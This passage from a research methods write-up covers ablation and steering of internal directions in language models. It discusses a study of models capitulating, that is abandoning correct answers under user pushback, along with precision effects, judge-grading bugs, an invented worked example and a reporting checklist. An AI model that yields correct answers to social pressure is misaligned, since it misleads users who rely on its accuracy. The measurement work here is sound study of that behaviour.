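Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect in Qwen2.5-7B was 6.2 points stronger than in Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval of about 1.3 to 11.1, so those two effects probably differ. It was 2.7 points stronger than in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but with an interval of about −2.6 to 8.0, which includes zero. The data therefore don't show that the accepted direction in Qwen2.5-7B had more effect than the rejected one in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

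Qwen2.5-14B could have provided a fourth data point. Its direction passed the threshold, so the plan required an ablation, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed it because of a spending limit that was also in the plan. They expect the ablation to have no effect, so running it would be a useful test of their claim.

Comparing directions within one model avoids differences in size and training. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this with a family of directions

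w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where d is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction like a probe's, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at equal KL divergence on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked best closer to the difference in means than detection did. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, so improving the probe can make the direction worse for steering.

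How well a probe's accuracy predicts steering also depends on how one measures accuracy. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's own output matrix to its intermediate states and measured how often the correct next word ranked first. Across 24 concepts, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. By contrast, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures, and all the answers were single tokens.

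These two studies make it unlikely that a single AUROC threshold could separate the directions a model uses from those it doesn't, although they tested steering and so don't directly contradict a claim about ablation. A threshold is still a reasonable way to choose which directions to test.

Aamir and Bin Adil tested only full removal. They did not vary the strength, and they say that they did not try steering, although they expect that adding the direction should increase capitulation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* shows what such a test can add. Besides the ablations, Jalal-Kamali added the direction for derailed responses to Llama-3.3-70B at seven signed strengths:

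| Coefficient α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The hidden states had a typical length of 12.1, so the strongest edits added a vector about as long as the state itself, but the text stayed fluent. At that strength, the signed part of the effect was 43 points and the shared part only 3, which is hard to explain as general damage. The sweep had no random direction for comparison, but together with the ablations it gives stronger evidence that the output depends on the direction than a single ablation could.

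### Measurement problems

Several choices that look like technical details changed the results of the capitulation study. The first was numerical precision. Computers can store each of a model's numbers in 32 bits, or in 16 to save memory. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model in two 16-bit formats, only 88.4% and 89.6% of its conversations received the same label as at 32 bits, so they used 32 bits throughout.

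Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* how such small rounding errors can matter. If the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching between two 16-bit formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of school mathematics problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can also change with the type and number of processors and with the number of prompts processed at once.

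Even if rounding changes one label in ten, the changes can partly cancel. If it changed 60 of 600 labels, and each change was equally likely to add or remove a reversal, the net change would typically be about √60, or 8 reversals, which is 1.3 points. The ablation in Qwen2.5-7B removed about 29 reversals, or 4.8 points, so rounding alone is an unlikely explanation as long as the edited and unedited runs use the same precision.

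Aamir and Bin Adil needed a different program to edit hidden states during generation from the one they used for ordinary runs, and it caused more repetition loops. Llama-3.1-8B fell into loops in 13.3% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the ordinary program. There were 94 loops with the ablation and 94 without it, so they don't obviously favour either condition.

Loops can still hide an effect, because the edit can't have its normal effect on collapsed text. If the true effect were −4.8 points in the other 87% of conversations and zero in the loops, the average would be about −4.2. That is outside Llama's interval, so dilution by loops doesn't explain the null result. The model may still behave differently in the two programs in other ways.

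The wording of the user's messages also affected the results. When the user said that the model's own friends disagreed with it, some models replied that they had no friends. The judge counted this as abandoning the answer, although the model had only responded to the framing. Between 50% and 99% of apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were replies of this kind. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the planned wordings and added a second round of grading to separate these replies from real abandonments. In their earlier test, which used one sentence per type, emotional appeals had seemed far more effective than simple doubt in Llama-3.2-1B, but the difference disappeared when they used five wordings.

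Grading can go wrong in simpler ways. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, so a program that searches for that word marks it as correct. In Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier study, this kind of grading underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points. Using a language model as the judge avoided that error, but the program that read the judge's verdicts initially searched for "CORRECT", which also occurs in "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the bug because a small model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly.

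In the later study, the judge agreed with one of the authors on 81% of 200 conversations. Those conversations all came from two of the smaller models, so the judge's accuracy on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models is less certain.

A preregistered rule can turn out to be poor. When Aamir and Bin Adil searched for capitulation signals in single attention heads, the best of 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840. The best head in shuffled data exceeded 0.821 only 5% of the time, so the score looked like a real signal. But the plan also required the head to exceed its own shuffled average by two standard deviations. That head's shuffled scores were so spread out that the threshold was 0.924, and the head failed. Aamir and Bin Adil reported the planned verdict as the main result and the alternative beside it, so readers can see what difference the rule made.

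### Reading an invented data set

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher has a direction that seems to track how story-like a text is, and a model writes stories from 60 prompts at four ablation strengths. The edit is h' = h − s(h·u − m)u, where h is the hidden state, u is the direction as a unit vector, s is the ablation strength and m is the average projection onto u. Full ablation (s = 1) sets every state's projection to m. Readers who don't know which edit produced a story rate it from 0 to 100. As controls, the researcher ablates 20 other directions along which the hidden states vary about as much, and averages their ratings.

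| Ablation strength s | Target | Matched controls | Loss, target | Loss, controls | Specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 71 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 55 | 69 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 41 | 64 | 31 | 8 | 23 |

The specific loss is the target's loss minus the controls' loss. Full ablation lowers story quality by 17 points, but removing an ordinary direction of similar variance lowers it by 3, so 14 points are specific to the target. At s = 1.5, the signal has half its original size and the opposite sign, and the quality loss grows to 31 points. The controls also do more harm at that strength, so reporting all 31 points would overstate the direction's contribution.

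Besides the averages, the researcher needs an interval for the specific loss, computed by resampling prompts, and the result for each control. If the 20 controls scored between 65 and 71 at full ablation, the target's 55 would stand out. If one of them scored 52, at least one other direction would be just as disruptive, and the result would be much less interesting.

Even with well-behaved controls, these data don't show whether the model needs the direction for stories in particular or for writing in general. Two further tests can help. The researcher adds and subtracts the direction at a strength where the text stays readable, and measures the effect of full ablation on arithmetic problems. Here are two possible results, also invented:

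| Measurement | No edit | Matched controls | Target, if specific to stories | Target, if general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story quality, full ablation | 72 | 69 | 55 | 55 |
| Story quality, direction added | 72 | 70 | 76 | 56 |
| Story quality, direction subtracted | 72 | 69 | 58 | 58 |
| Arithmetic accuracy, full ablation | 80% | 79% | 79% | 62% |

If the results look like the "specific" column, adding the direction improves stories and subtracting it harms them. The signed part of the effect is 9 points, compared with 0.5 for the controls, and arithmetic is no worse than under the controls. It would then be reasonable to say that story quality depends on the direction in this model, on these prompts and under this edit.

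In the "general" column, edits of either sign do about the same harm. The signed part is −1 and the shared part is −15, and full ablation also lowers the arithmetic score by 18 points. The model clearly depends on something along this direction, but there is little reason to think it is specific to stories. The ablation scores for stories are identical in the two cases, so the first experiment could not have distinguished them.

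Results may be mixed. For example, edits of both signs might harm stories while the arithmetic score stays at 79%. The response to the property could be curved, so that stories get worse with either too much or too little of it. But arithmetic might also just be harder to disrupt, so the researcher should check that some stronger edit lowers its score.

### What a report should state

- The exact model version, numerical precision and generation software, with the prompts in full.
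- How the researcher estimated the direction, on which texts, and its score on held-out questions or topics.
- The formula for the edit, its layers and tokens, the replacement value, and how the researcher chose them.
- What the controls match, how many there are, and how much each edit removes or adds.
- Scores for the target and the controls at every strength, for both signs of the additive edit, and on an unrelated task.
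- The number of collapsed outputs, the rules for excluding any, and how well the judge agrees with human readers.
- An interval for the difference between the target and the controls, resampled by question or prompt.
- What the researcher planned in advance, what changed, and which planned or exploratory runs are missing from the results.
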